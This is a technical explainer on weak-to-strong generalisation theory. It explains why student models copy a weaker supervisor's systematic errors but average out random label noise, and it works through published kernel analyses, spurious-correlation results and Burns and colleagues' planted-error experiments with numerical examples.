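Xue and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign in this way if the remainder acts as a nearly uniform fingerprint that is large compared with the penalty, the strong ceiling is nearly perfect, and the copied error is clearly smaller than the supervisor's total error. The student then fits the supervisor's labels almost exactly and still outperforms the supervisor on new inputs.

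Their example meets these conditions. On the training reviews, the student repeats the supervisor's labels, including the length error, and has the same mean squared error of 0.40. On new reviews its error is 0.16. The student in the variant fits the training labels just as well, but its error on new reviews is 0.40. So whether a student reproduces its supervisor's mistakes on the training data doesn't show whether it will repeat them on new data.

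A student that memorises in this way is also sensitive to individual examples. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that replacing a single training example can noticeably change the fitted function, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error. Benign overfitting concerns only that average, so it doesn't rule out a large error on an input that closely resembles a memorised one.

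The number of labels can also change whether the overfitting is benign, because a student given more labels from the same supervisor learns more of the supervisor's systematic error. In the film-review example, γ is 50 divided by the number of reviews, so more labels lower the effective penalty. Suppose the student represents length weakly, with an eigenvalue of 0.01, and β stays at 0.001. With 1,000 labels, the student copies about 3% of the squared length error to new inputs. With 100,000, it copies about 76%, assuming it has enough weak features for the remainder still to work as a fingerprint.

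More labels can also help, which is the main subject of *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024), the first analysis of benign overfitting in weak-to-strong learning. Wu and Sahai study classification with a supervisor whose yes-or-no labels are barely better than random guesses. Both models fit all their training labels exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. Wu and Sahai prove that the student either generalises or does no better than guessing, depending on how many weak labels it receives.

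Xue and colleagues' example shows how a supervisor this poor can be useful. With η = 0.01, the supervisor's label is 0.01y plus a length term about ten times as large, and its sign is correct for only 53% of reviews. A student that filters out length predicts 0.01y. Its squared error is 0.98, hardly better than the supervisor's 0.99, but its sign is always correct. But the student needs enough labels to detect a signal this weak. With 100 labels, the chance error in its estimate of the coefficient 0.01 is about as large as the coefficient itself, and with 10,000 it is about a tenth as large.

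Unlike the student in that example, Wu and Sahai's student can represent its supervisor completely. It succeeds because its features emphasise the true direction more strongly than the supervisor's wrong one, as in the upper rows of the table. Wu and Sahai also discuss the opposite case, in which the student's features emphasise the wrong direction more strongly and the student imitates its supervisor.

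Oh and colleagues prove a similar result for their feature-learning network. Their inputs resemble images cut into three patches, two with a signal about the correct answer and one with noise. Each signal is either easy or hard. The supervisor can only guess when both signals are hard. The student can learn the hard signals from inputs that contain one of each kind, because the supervisor can use the easy signal to label those inputs correctly.

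When data are scarce, the student memorises the supervisor's wrong labels through the noise patches, which differ in every input and so identify it. Oh and colleagues prove that this memorisation is harmful only below a certain number of weak labels.

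## Why does random error average out while systematic error stays?

A student learns from many labels, and adding more of them averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose d perpendicular features of length 1 span the student's subspace. To set the weight on one feature, least squares in effect multiplies each label by the feature's value for that input and averages the products over all N training examples.

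Independent label noise with variance σ² adds a separate random amount to each product. These amounts partly cancel, so the average of N of them has variance σ²/N. Because the student fits d weights, the noise causes a squared error of about σ²d/N. For Gaussian features and new inputs, Dong and colleagues give the exact error as σ²d/(N − d − 1), which is close to σ²d/N when N is much larger than d.

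A systematic error e adds e(x) times the feature's value to each product. The average of these additions converges to the inner product of e with the feature, which is generally not zero. The sum of the squared inner products over the d features is ‖Pe‖², the copied error. Extra labels only make the student reproduce this error more precisely, or copy more of it if they also widen the student's dominant subspace.

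Suppose a student has 50 features and 10,000 labels, and the noise variance is 0.25. The noise adds 0.25 × 50/10,000 = 0.00125 to the student's squared error. A systematic error with the same mean square adds 0.125, 100 times as much, if half of its mean square lies inside the student's subspace. With a million labels, the noise adds only 0.0000125, but the systematic error still adds 0.125. Even with 10,000 labels, a systematic error would add as much as the noise if only 0.5% of its mean square lay inside the subspace.

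The half outside the subspace disappears only with enough labels. Its product with each feature averages zero over all possible inputs, but not exactly zero over 10,000 of them. Wu and colleagues treat any part of the target that a learner can't express as noise, adding its squared size to the noise variance. Here it contributes about 0.125 × 50/10,000, or 0.0006. Filtering a systematic error is therefore also a form of averaging, but it works only across different inputs. An annotator's random slips can cancel when the same review is labeled five times, but a supervisor with a fixed error repeats it each time.

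### Flipped labels

The same contrast appears in classification, where an error turns a label of +1 into −1 or vice versa. Suppose an annotator gives the wrong label with probability 0.2, regardless of the review. Favourable reviews then have an average label of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and unfavourable ones have an average of −0.6. In general, a flip rate of η multiplies the average label by 1 − 2η. The sign stays the same as long as η is below one half, so a student that learns the average label classifies every review correctly.

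In squared-error terms, these flips have both a systematic and a random part. A flipped label is off by 2, so the mean squared error is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The flips shrink the average label from 1 to 0.6, which accounts for 0.16 of this error. This shrinkage is a repeatable function of the input, so the student copies it, but that does no harm when only the sign counts. The other 0.64 is independent variation that averages out.

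Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents a more general version of this result, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. At a flip rate of η, a rule with a true error rate of R disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)R of the noisy labels. If η is 0.2, rules with true error rates of 0%, 10% and 30% disagree with 20%, 26% and 38% of the labels. The noise preserves their order, so the rule that fits the noisy labels best is also the most accurate one available, even if none is perfect.

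Random label flips make the differences between rules smaller, so the learner needs more labels to tell them apart. In Diochnos's guarantee, the number of labels grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. Compared with almost no noise, this means about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

All this depends on the flip rate being the same for every input. In an invented example, film reviews have a tone score s spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a review is favourable if s is above zero. With unlimited data, the student fits a straight line to the labels by least squares and calls a review favourable where the line is above zero. Each of three supervisors gets 20% of the labels wrong.

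| Which labels are wrong | Line the student learns | Its decision boundary | Reviews it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 0.9s | 0 | 0% |
| All mildly favourable reviews (s from 0 to 0.4) | 1.26s − 0.4 | 0.32 | 16% |
| All very favourable reviews (s above 0.6) | 0.54s − 0.4 | 0.74 | 37% |

Random flips flatten the line without moving the point where it crosses zero. When the second supervisor marks mild praise as unfavourable, the boundary moves most of the way to where that supervisor puts it. The third supervisor, which perhaps mistakes strong praise for sarcasm, produces a student much worse than itself. A straight line can't reproduce an isolated patch of mistakes at one end, so the whole line drops and flattens, and the student misclassifies many reviews that its supervisor labelled correctly. The student copies 58% of this supervisor's squared error, compared with 22%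 of the second's.

Flip rates can also vary between inputs but stay below one half for every input, for instance because some reviews are harder to judge. Diochnos calls this by its standard name, Massart noise. Each input's average label still has the right sign, so the true rule remains the best fit for any student that can express it.

If the student can't represent the true rule, the supervisor's errors may change how the remaining rules rank. Suppose rule A is wrong on 10% of reviews, all of which the supervisor labels correctly. Rule B is wrong on a different 30%, where the supervisor flips 45% of the labels. Compared with the true rule, A's mistakes add 10 percentage points of disagreement with the labels. B's add only 3, because B disagrees with 55% of the labels on those reviews and the true rule already disagrees with 45%. Training therefore favors rule B, although it makes three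 times as many mistakes.

### Estimation error: fixed for the supervisor, random for some students

A trained supervisor repeats its estimation error every time it sees the same input, so by the argument so far the student should copy whatever part lies in its subspace. Dong and colleagues worked out how large that part is. In their setup, the supervisor uses d_w features to fit n true labels that contain noise of variance σ². The student then uses d_s features to fit N of the supervisor's labels. Both use least squares with almost no penalty, and the features are Gaussian. The expected squared errors that result from the noise are

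supervisor: σ² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² × [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

Here d_o is the overlap dimension, which Dong and colleagues call the correlation dimension. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two models' subspaces. If the models share 10 directions exactly and the rest are perpendicular, the overlap is 10. The overlap is also 10 if 20 pairs of directions meet at 45 degrees, because each pair adds one half.

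Suppose the supervisor has 100 features and 1,000 true labels, the student has 20 features and 10,000 weak labels, and the overlap is 10. If we divide by n = 1,000 for simplicity, the supervisor's estimation error is 100/1,000 = 0.1 times the noise variance, and the student's is (10 + 0.002 × 90)/1,000, or about 0.0102 times. The exact divisor is 899, which gives 0.111 and 0.0113. With either divisor, the student has about a tenth of the supervisor's estimation error.

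Nearly all of what remains comes from the overlap. The 10 shared dimensions contribute 10 units to the bracket, and the other 90 contribute 0.18. With 100,000 weak labels, the contribution from the other 90 would fall to 0.018, but the shared dimensions would still contribute 10.

The error from the 90 dimensions outside the overlap almost vanishes because an error can be fixed for the supervisor and still be unrelated to anything the student represents. Suppose that, through an accident of its training sample, a supervisor marks long reviews up and short ones down, and that length is unrelated to tone. A student that represents only tone receives the same mixture of too-high and too-low labels for favourable and unfavourable reviews. Over thousands of reviews these errors cancel, just as they would if the supervisor had tossed a coin for each one. If the student also represents length, the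 errors correlate with one of its features and don't cancel.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with recognising a car's brand. A student might use the logo, which takes few features, while its supervisor uses the car's overall design, which takes many. The supervisor's mistakes about design would then be almost unrelated to the logo. But if both models can express the right answer, their subspaces must overlap because both contain that answer, and the student copies the supervisor's estimation error in the direction of that answer.

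More labels from the same supervisor can't reduce the error in the overlap, but labels from other supervisors can. If ten supervisors each train on their own 1,000 true labels, averaging their answers divides the expected estimation error by ten, both inside and outside the overlap, but doesn't reduce the error from a blind spot that all ten share.

In the numerical example, the student learns better from the weak labels than from the original true labels. If it trained directly on the 1,000 noisy true labels, its error would be 20/979, or about 0.020 times the noise variance, compared with 0.0113 from weak supervision. The advantage disappears if the supervisor's features include all 20 of the student's, because the student's error then rises to 0.022.

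These comparisons leave out blind spots, which Dong and colleagues assume to be small compared with the noise in the true labels. Such blind spots can still be large compared with the true function. In their simulation with an overlap of 10, the noise variance is 0.01, but their settings imply that the true function has a mean square of only about 0.0003, and the supervisor's features miss roughly four fifths of that. The simulation's close match to the formula is good evidence for how estimation error passes to the student, but it hardly tests what happens when a supervisor's blind spot matters.

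They also tested the idea on estimating age from photographs of faces. Five image models from the ResNet family each supervised the same student. The student tended to recover more of the performance gap (a higher PGR) when the overlap was smaller relative to the supervisor's dimension. Since the five supervisors differed in other ways too, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. In a more direct test, they added independent noise to the true training labels, and the PGR rose, as it should if the student gains by removing estimation error.

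### Blind spots

Unlimited true labels remove a supervisor's estimation error but not its blind spots. Wu and colleagues write the true function as w* and the projections onto the supervisor's and student's features as Π_T and Π_S (T stands for teacher). The part of the truth that the supervisor's features miss is Π_T^⊥ w*. In this notation, the shortfall from the strong ceiling that remains even with unlimited weak labels is

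½‖Π_S Π_T^⊥ w*‖²

This is half the squared size of the part of the blind spot that the student could have expressed.

Suppose 90% of the squared size of the truth depends on which words a review contains and 10% depends on sarcasm. The supervisor's features capture only words, while the student's capture both. The supervisor's labels don't reflect sarcasm, so the student learns to give it no weight. The supervisor and student both have a mean squared error of 0.1 (0.05 in the halved version), while the same student trained on true labels would have none. The PGR is zero no matter how many reviews the supervisor labels.

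The student does no better than its supervisor in this example because its features include all of the supervisor's. A blind-spot error is the difference between the supervisor's answer and the truth, so a student that can express both can also express the error. It then copies the whole error, except for what a penalty or early stopping removes. A student that can express the truth gains from projection only if it can't express part of the supervisor's answer, as in the earlier example where the supervisor confused tone with length and the student had no feature for length.

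Wu and colleagues prove that, with finite data, three parts together bound how far the student falls short of its best possible performance.

| Part of the bound | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Propagated supervisor error | The supervisor's estimation error, copied one for one along directions the student has learned and heavily damped along others | More true labels for the supervisor |
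| The student's optimisation error | The student's own imprecision in fitting the weak labels | More weak labels |
| Alignment bias | The supervisor's blind spot along directions the student has learned, and parts of the truth along directions it hasn't | For the blind spot, no amount of data |

As in the earlier results on early stopping, a student that trains longer learns more of the truth but also more of the supervisor's error, so Wu and colleagues find a best stopping point. They also note that a developer can lower the step size as the number of weak labels grows, so that the student learns the same directions but fits them more precisely.

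Their guarantee of a weak-to-strong gain assumes that the supervisor has no blind spots. It also assumes that the truth lies entirely in each model's leading directions, which keeps the third part of the bound from undermining the guarantee. Under these assumptions, and with enough weak labels, the student keeps the supervisor's estimation error in the few directions that matter and reduces it elsewhere.

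Leaving out blind spots changes what the theory predicts as the supervisor improves. Wu and colleagues, who leave them out, find that the PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor trains on more true labels. Dong and colleagues allow for small blind spots and find that their lower bound on the PGR falls instead. They also saw the PGR itself fall on the face images.

Suppose the noise variance in the earlier example is 1, and we add a blind spot of size 0.01 inside the student's subspace. With 1,000 true labels, the supervisor's error is about 0.12 and the student's is 0.021, a reduction of 82%. With 100,000 true labels, the supervisor's error is 0.0110 and the student's is 0.0101, a reduction of only 8%. The better-trained supervisor produces a better student, but the reduction is smaller because most of the supervisor's remaining error is the blind spot, which the student copies.

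### Do other guarantees assume the same?

Several other guarantees also cover blind spots weakly or not at all. Dong and colleagues prove a large reduction only for estimation error. For blind spots, they prove in general that the student's error exceeds the supervisor's by at most the student's own approximation error. They show that the student's error from blind spots can be strictly lower than the supervisor's in a special case, but they don't say by how much. Moniri and Hassani give both models the same features, so the student can't express anything that the supervisor can't.

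The results of Charikar and colleagues and of Li and Cai cover supervisors with blind spots, but neither guarantees a gain in the sarcasm example, where the student reproduces its supervisor exactly.

Oliveira and Paquette, Wu and Sahai, and Oh and colleagues prove that a student can substantially outperform a supervisor with blind spots, but only under the more specific conditions described earlier. For example, Oh and colleagues' student needs inputs that contain both an easy signal and a hard one. In the sarcasm example, these would be sarcastic reviews that also contain plain words of criticism.

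*Trust Functions* (2026) gives a similar summary of the theory, in which students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows correction. The kernel results make that condition more precise. Estimation error can usually be corrected in part, because chance spreads it over all the supervisor's features and the student shares only some of them. Error from a blind spot does not tend to spread this way, and the student may be able to learn all of it.

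### The four cases

The completed table below uses the student with 50 features and an error with a mean square of 0.25. As before, the lower row includes both estimation error and blind spots.

| | Inside the student's dominant subspace | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Random (independent label noise) | The student copies this part, but only 50/N of the noise falls here. It leaves an error of 0.00125 with 10,000 labels and 0.0000125 with a million. | The student filters out this part, which is 99.5% of the noise with 10,000 labels. |
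| Systematic | The student copies the error in full. If all of it lies here, it leaves 0.25 with any number of labels. | The error averages out across inputs as noise does. If all of it lies here, it leaves about 0.00125 with 10,000 labels and 0.0000125 with a million. |

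## What happens when the supervisor relies on a spurious correlation?

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict the answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model trained on photographs of them may rely on the background and mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. These mistakes are systematic because the model repeats them on similar photographs. Liu, Dong and Lei (2026) built and solved a kernel model of this bias in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* They found that what the student copies from the supervisor depends on the photographs each was trained on, as well as on the features each uses.

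### Core features and group features

Each input has core features, which determine the answer, and group features, which don't. In photographs of cows and camels, the core features describe the animal, and the group features describe whether the background is typical for that animal. Photographs with typical backgrounds form the majority group, and the rest form the minority. The minority's share is η_ℓ in the supervisor's labelled training data, η_u in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, and η_t in the test data.

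In this regression task, the true answer is a weighted sum of d_z core features, and the supervisor's training labels add noise of variance σ_y². There are far fewer group features, each with variance σ_ξ², and their averages differ between the two groups.

Both models represent all the core features, along with products of core and group features. These products encode the background. If a cow counts as +1 and a camel as −1, multiplying by +1 for a typical photograph and −1 for an atypical one gives +1 for a pasture and −1 for a desert. The supervisor uses p_T − 1 group features, for a total of p_T × d_z features. The student uses p_S − 1 group features, no more than the supervisor. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may have learned in pretraining where cows and camels live, so it can encode "typical" more compactly.

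The correct weight on every product is zero, but a supervisor with limited data fits part of the noise in its labels and so gives the products some weight. Its answers then vary with the background.

The matrix Ξ measures how similar the two models' group features are. Its squared norm, ‖Ξ‖², is Dong and colleagues' overlap dimension, computed on the group features alone. It is 0 if the models encode the background in unrelated ways and p_S − 1 if the supervisor's group features include all of the student's.

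### The two error formulas

With one core feature z and one group feature t, the supervisor predicts z(a + bt), where b should be zero. Its error is then z times a straight line in t. Like any fitted line, this one is most reliable near the average t in the training data and less reliable farther from it. A supervisor trained mostly on typical backgrounds is therefore least reliable on atypical ones.

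Now suppose the student has no feature related to t. It can't copy the slope of the line, so it learns the line's average height over its own training data. If the student's photographs have the same average t as the supervisor's, this is the line's height where the line is most accurate. Otherwise, it is the height at a point where the supervisor was extrapolating.

For any number of features, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected squared errors approach

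supervisor: σ_y² (d_z/n) × [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)²‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ²]

student: σ_y² (d_z/n) × [1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖²/σ_ξ² + E]

Here n is the number of true labels, μ_T is the difference between the two groups' averages in the supervisor's group features, and μ_S is the same difference in the student's group features. The term E is proportional to d_z/N, where N is the number of weak labels, so it is negligible when N is large. Like the simplified version of Dong and colleagues' formula, these expressions divide by n alone, so they are accurate only if n is much larger than the supervisor's number of features.

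The terms p_T and 1 + ‖Ξ‖² are ordinary estimation error and match Dong and colleagues' result. The squared terms after them come from the spurious correlation. The supervisor's squared term depends on how far the mix of backgrounds in the test data is from the mix in the supervisor's training data. The student's squared term has one part for the mismatch between the student's data and the supervisor's, and another for the mismatch between the student's data and the test data. The second part matters only if the two models' group features overlap.

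If the two models have identical group features, the parts add up to (η_t − η_ℓ)μ_T, and the student has the same error as its supervisor, whatever photographs it trains on. If the features differ and η_u equals η_ℓ, a student with enough weak labels outperforms its supervisor, and the gain increases as the features become less similar.

When there is little overlap, the best minority share for the student's data is close to the share in the supervisor's data, even if the test data are balanced. The best share rises as the student's overlapping features separate the groups more strongly. In one set of simulations with η_ℓ = 0.1, it rose from 0.10 to 0.34.

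### When the student does worse than its supervisor

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the student does worse even with unlimited weak labels. The minority makes up 0.4 of the supervisor's data, 0.1 of the student's and 0.5 of the test data, and the models' group features have no similarity. Let m = ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ², the squared separation between the groups relative to the variance within them. Leaving out the common factor σ_y²(d_z/n), the errors are

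supervisor: p_T + (0.5 − 0.4)²m = p_T + 0.01m

student: 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)²m = 1 + 0.09m

The gain is p_T − 1 − 0.08m, which is negative when m is greater than 12.5(p_T − 1). For a supervisor with one group feature, p_T is 2, so the gain is negative when the groups are more than √12.5, or about 3.5, standard deviations apart.

The table below applies the formulas with p_T = 2 and m = 20. The test data are balanced and the models' group features are unrelated.

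| Minority share, supervisor's data | Minority share, student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.80 | −0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.05 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.05 | 5.05 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show that when the supervisor is biased, balancing only the student's data raises the student's error from 1 to 5.05, even though its training data then have the same mix as the test data.

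The negative gain in the second row depends on a simplification in the proof. The paper describes two clusters of photographs, one for each group, but the proof treats each dataset as a single cluster whose centre lies between them. Setting η_t to 0 and then to 1 in the formulas gives a supervisor error in the second row of 5.2 on the majority and 9.2 on the minority. The error on a balanced test set should be the average of these, 7.2, but the formula gives 2.2. The student's error is 2.8 on both groups, which is higher than 2.2 but lower than 7.2.

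If the calculation is repeated with two separate clusters and a student whose group features don't distinguish the groups at all, the gain is p_T − 1 − 0.07m/(1 + 0.24m). The fraction is always below 0.3 and p_T is at least 2, so the gain is positive for any separation. With the table's values, the gain is 0.76. The mismatch still raises the student's error from 1 to 1.31, but not enough to cancel the gain. The threshold of 12.5(p_T − 1) therefore holds for the single-cluster model but not for two distinct groups.

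*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in practice, plain weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors when the student's data differ in distribution from theirs.

### Tests on four image datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of mismatch with five pretrained image models, which form ten possible supervisor–student pairs. They froze each model and trained only a classification layer on top, so the features were fixed, as the theory assumes. Each of their four datasets has an attribute that is irrelevant to the label but usually occurs with it.

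The researchers trained the supervisor on balanced data in one set of runs and on data with the original imbalance in another. In both sets, they varied the minority share in the student's data. The last two columns count the pairs that changed in the direction the theory predicts, measured by average accuracy on balanced test data.

| Dataset | Label and misleading feature | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose with more minority examples | Biased supervisor: gain fell when the student's data were balanced |
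|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; land or water background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Age of a face; gender | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog; indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object; background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With a biased supervisor, the average gain was positive on all four datasets when the student's data had the same imbalance as the supervisor's. Balancing only the student's data reduced the gain for 32 of the 40 combinations of supervisor-student pair and dataset. Because the supervisor and test data stayed the same, the smaller gains mean that the students were less accurate.

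This is surprising because balancing the data is a standard way to stop a model from relying on the background, and it works when the labels are correct. Here the labels come from a supervisor that is least reliable on atypical photographs, and balancing gives the student more of them. Even for accuracy on the worst-served group, the student's gain over the supervisor was smaller with balanced data in 22 of the 30 combinations where Liu and colleagues could measure it.

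The counts are in the direction the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence than 40 independent tests would be, because the pairs are all drawn from the same five models. They also come from classification, while the theorems are about regression, so they can't be used to test the size of the effect.

### Retraining on confident examples

A developer often can't change the supervisor's training data and may not know which examples belong to the minority. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a second round of training that doesn't use group labels. After the student has learned from all the weak labels, the developer retrains it on only the examples where it is most confident. The retraining uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less harshly than standard cross-entropy does, so a wrong label does less damage.

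If the supervisor is biased and the student's data are balanced, the confident examples come almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of them have correct labels. Selecting them moves the student's data closer to the supervisor's mix of groups, which the theory predicts will help.

The researchers tested the method in the two most mismatched settings, where either the supervisor's or the student's data was balanced and the other kept its original imbalance. The method improved average accuracy over plain weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean improvements below are relative, so a 5% improvement on an accuracy of 80% gives 84%.

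| Dataset | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.02% | 21.14% |
| BFFHQ | 4.32% | 3.81% |
| BG-COCO | 7.50% | 7.73% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.73% | Not defined |

The three exceptions were losses of 1.37% on BFFHQ and of 3.07% and 3.52% on BG-COCO. All three occurred with a biased supervisor, balanced student data and a model pair that included MAE, which learned its features by filling in hidden parts of images. MAE pairs also had some of the largest improvements, including 24% on ImageNet-9, so MAE alone doesn't explain the losses.

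Liu and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. With a biased supervisor, retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Using the usual loss lowered it by at most 1 point. This fits the explanation that selection helps by changing the mix of examples. With a balanced supervisor, the two parts mattered about equally on most datasets.

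The researchers used grid search to choose the method's two settings, the fraction of examples to keep and the strength of the modified loss. Where they needed validation data, they set aside a fifth of the balanced test set. A developer who has no correctly labelled, balanced data would need another way to choose the settings.

### A bias that more data removes

Both models in this theory can express the truth exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that a supervisor with unlimited true labels gives every product feature a weight of zero, even if atypical photographs are rare in its data. With finite data, its entire error is inversely proportional to the number of true labels. For example, with 10 core features and a noise variance of 1, the supervisor in the last two rows of the earlier table has an error of 0.0605 with 1,000 true labels and 0.00605 with 10,000.

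The bias is therefore estimation error, which grows when the test photographs differ from the supervisor's, and not a blind spot of the kind Wu and colleagues analysed. *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a set of slides by Lei, one of the paper's three authors, separates students that have knowledge their supervisors lack from students that use the same knowledge more efficiently. The spurious-correlation theory covers only the second kind. Its guarantee for matched data doesn't extend to a supervisor that would still rely on the background after seeing any number of correctly labelled photographs.

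Students can also inherit such biases. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that in distillation, where a student learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, the student may amplify the bias left in a partly corrected teacher. A ridge penalty can create a lasting bias too. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that penalties bias kernel regression in a way that depends on the input distribution.

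For example, suppose the true answer is z, and the group feature t has an average of 1 and a variance of 1 in the supervisor's data. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 and unlimited true labels, the supervisor predicts z(0.84 + 0.08t). It puts some weight on the product zt because the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one. Its answers therefore vary with the background no matter how many labels it gets, and a student that represents zt strongly learns to do the same.

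## What do experiments with planted errors show?

The claim that a student copies some errors and filters out others is easiest to test when the experimenter chooses the errors. The experimenter takes correct labels, corrupts the same share of them in several ways, and trains the same student on each version. If only the error rate mattered, the students would perform alike. Burns and colleagues reported the first direct tests of this kind in an appendix to their 2023 paper, before the theories described above existed.

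### Probes on science questions

The simplest test used SciQ, a dataset of science questions, each paired with an answer that is either correct or incorrect. Burns and colleagues took the internal activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family as a fixed list of features. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the first k features. Supervisor probes used a smaller k than student probes, so each student had all of its supervisor's features and more. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 examples for the students.

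The students hardly improved on their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with their supervisors substantially more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes.

As in the earlier sarcasm example, the student's features include all of its supervisor's, so the projection rule predicts zero gain. Under Li and Cai's formula, the gain is zero even if the student can't fully express the truth. The rule is exact only for squared error and unlimited data, but the models here were classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels. The agreement was slightly below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

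*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* proves that a student whose features strongly favour the truth doesn't have to copy a supervisor it can represent. But the light penalty matters here, because with almost no penalty and more than enough labels, a probe uses its weak features nearly as readily as its strong ones.

In the second test, the researchers discarded the supervisors' answers and instead flipped true labels at random until the labels were as accurate as the supervisors had been. This time the students were substantially more accurate than their labels. Random flips are unrelated to the student's features, so their effects mostly cancel when there are enough labels.

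The third test combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student, which had all the features, removed the random flips but kept the supervisor's own errors, and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

This third result implies that a weak-to-strong gain does not necessarily mean the student has corrected its supervisor's systematic mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time and someone flips 20% of its labels at random, which leaves them 68% accurate. A student that exactly reproduces the supervisor's original labels scores 80%, 12 points better than the labels it was trained on. If the strong ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 12/22, or 0.55, even though the student has copied every systematic mistake the supervisor made.

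Adding noise doesn't remove systematic errors either. Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some real weak labels, hoping to make the supervisor harder to imitate. The students did imitate it less well, especially early in training, but their final results didn't improve.

### Six kinds of error at the same rate

The next experiment covered several language datasets. For each one, the researchers compared a weak model's labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate. They made these by flipping true labels, either at random or on a chosen group of examples:

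- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was most confidently correct

The PGR varied greatly between the six sets. Burns and colleagues plot it separately for each dataset, and their written summary is that students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

The course of training also differed between the sets. When the errors came from a weak model, the student often improved at first and then began to pick up the supervisor's mistakes. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, it began to pick up the mistakes much sooner. When labels were flipped at random, the student often kept improving until the end of training.

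Early stopping in a linear model produces a rise and fall like this, because the student fits its strongest directions first. Oh and colleagues propose a different mechanism for networks that learn their own features. Once the student handles the correctly labelled examples well, they hardly affect its training, so the wrongly labelled ones dominate the updates and the student may start to forget what it had learned. We can't distinguish the two explanations from the training curves alone.

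The longest-prompt errors are slightly odd in kernel terms, though they look like the simplest case of a systematic error. The supervisor gives the opposite of the right answer on long prompts, rather than favouring them. Suppose the truth y is +1 or −1 and the longest 20% of prompts have flipped labels, with length unrelated to y. A linear student that represents y and length separately can't express "reverse the answer if the prompt is long". It learns 0.6y, just as it would from random flips at the same rate, and gets every sign right. Its squared error is only 20% of the supervisor's.

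To copy the rule, the student needs a feature for the product of the truth and length, similar to the products of core and group features in Liu and colleagues' theory of spurious correlations. With that feature, it copies 100% of the error and is wrong on every long prompt. Burns and colleagues' students picked up this error very quickly, which suggests that large language models either already have such product features or form them easily during fine-tuning.

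The earlier tone example can illustrate the two sets based on the strong model's confidence. In that example, the tone score s is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the student fits a straight line to labels of +1 and −1. With true labels, it learns the line 1.5s.

| Which labels are wrong | Line learned at a 20% error rate | Line learned at a 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The least clear reviews (s closest to 0) | 1.38s | 1.23s |
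| Random reviews | 0.90s | 0.60s |
| The clearest reviews (s furthest from 0) | 0.42s | −0.03s |

Errors on the clearest reviews do the most damage, while errors on unclear reviews do the least because those reviews have little influence on the slope. At an error rate of 30%, placing the errors on the clearest reviews reverses the slope's sign, and the student gets every review wrong even though 70% of its labels were right.

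### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also used these label sets to test their best-known method, the auxiliary confidence loss. It changes the target the student trains towards. Instead of the supervisor's label alone, the target is a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of the examples in each batch fall above it. This works for datasets with two equally common answers but is hard to extend to many classes. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

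Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, the student gives it 80%, and the threshold is 50%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its disagreement. At this weight, the target is always on the student's side of the threshold, since it is at least 0.75 when the student's probability is above the threshold and at most 0.25 when it is below.

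The method therefore depends on what the student learns while α is still small. If it learns the truth before the supervisor's mistakes, the loss reinforces the right answers. This is somewhat like early stopping, but without having to choose when to stop. However, the target depends on the student's own predictions, so the student is no longer linear in the labels and the projection rule doesn't strictly apply.

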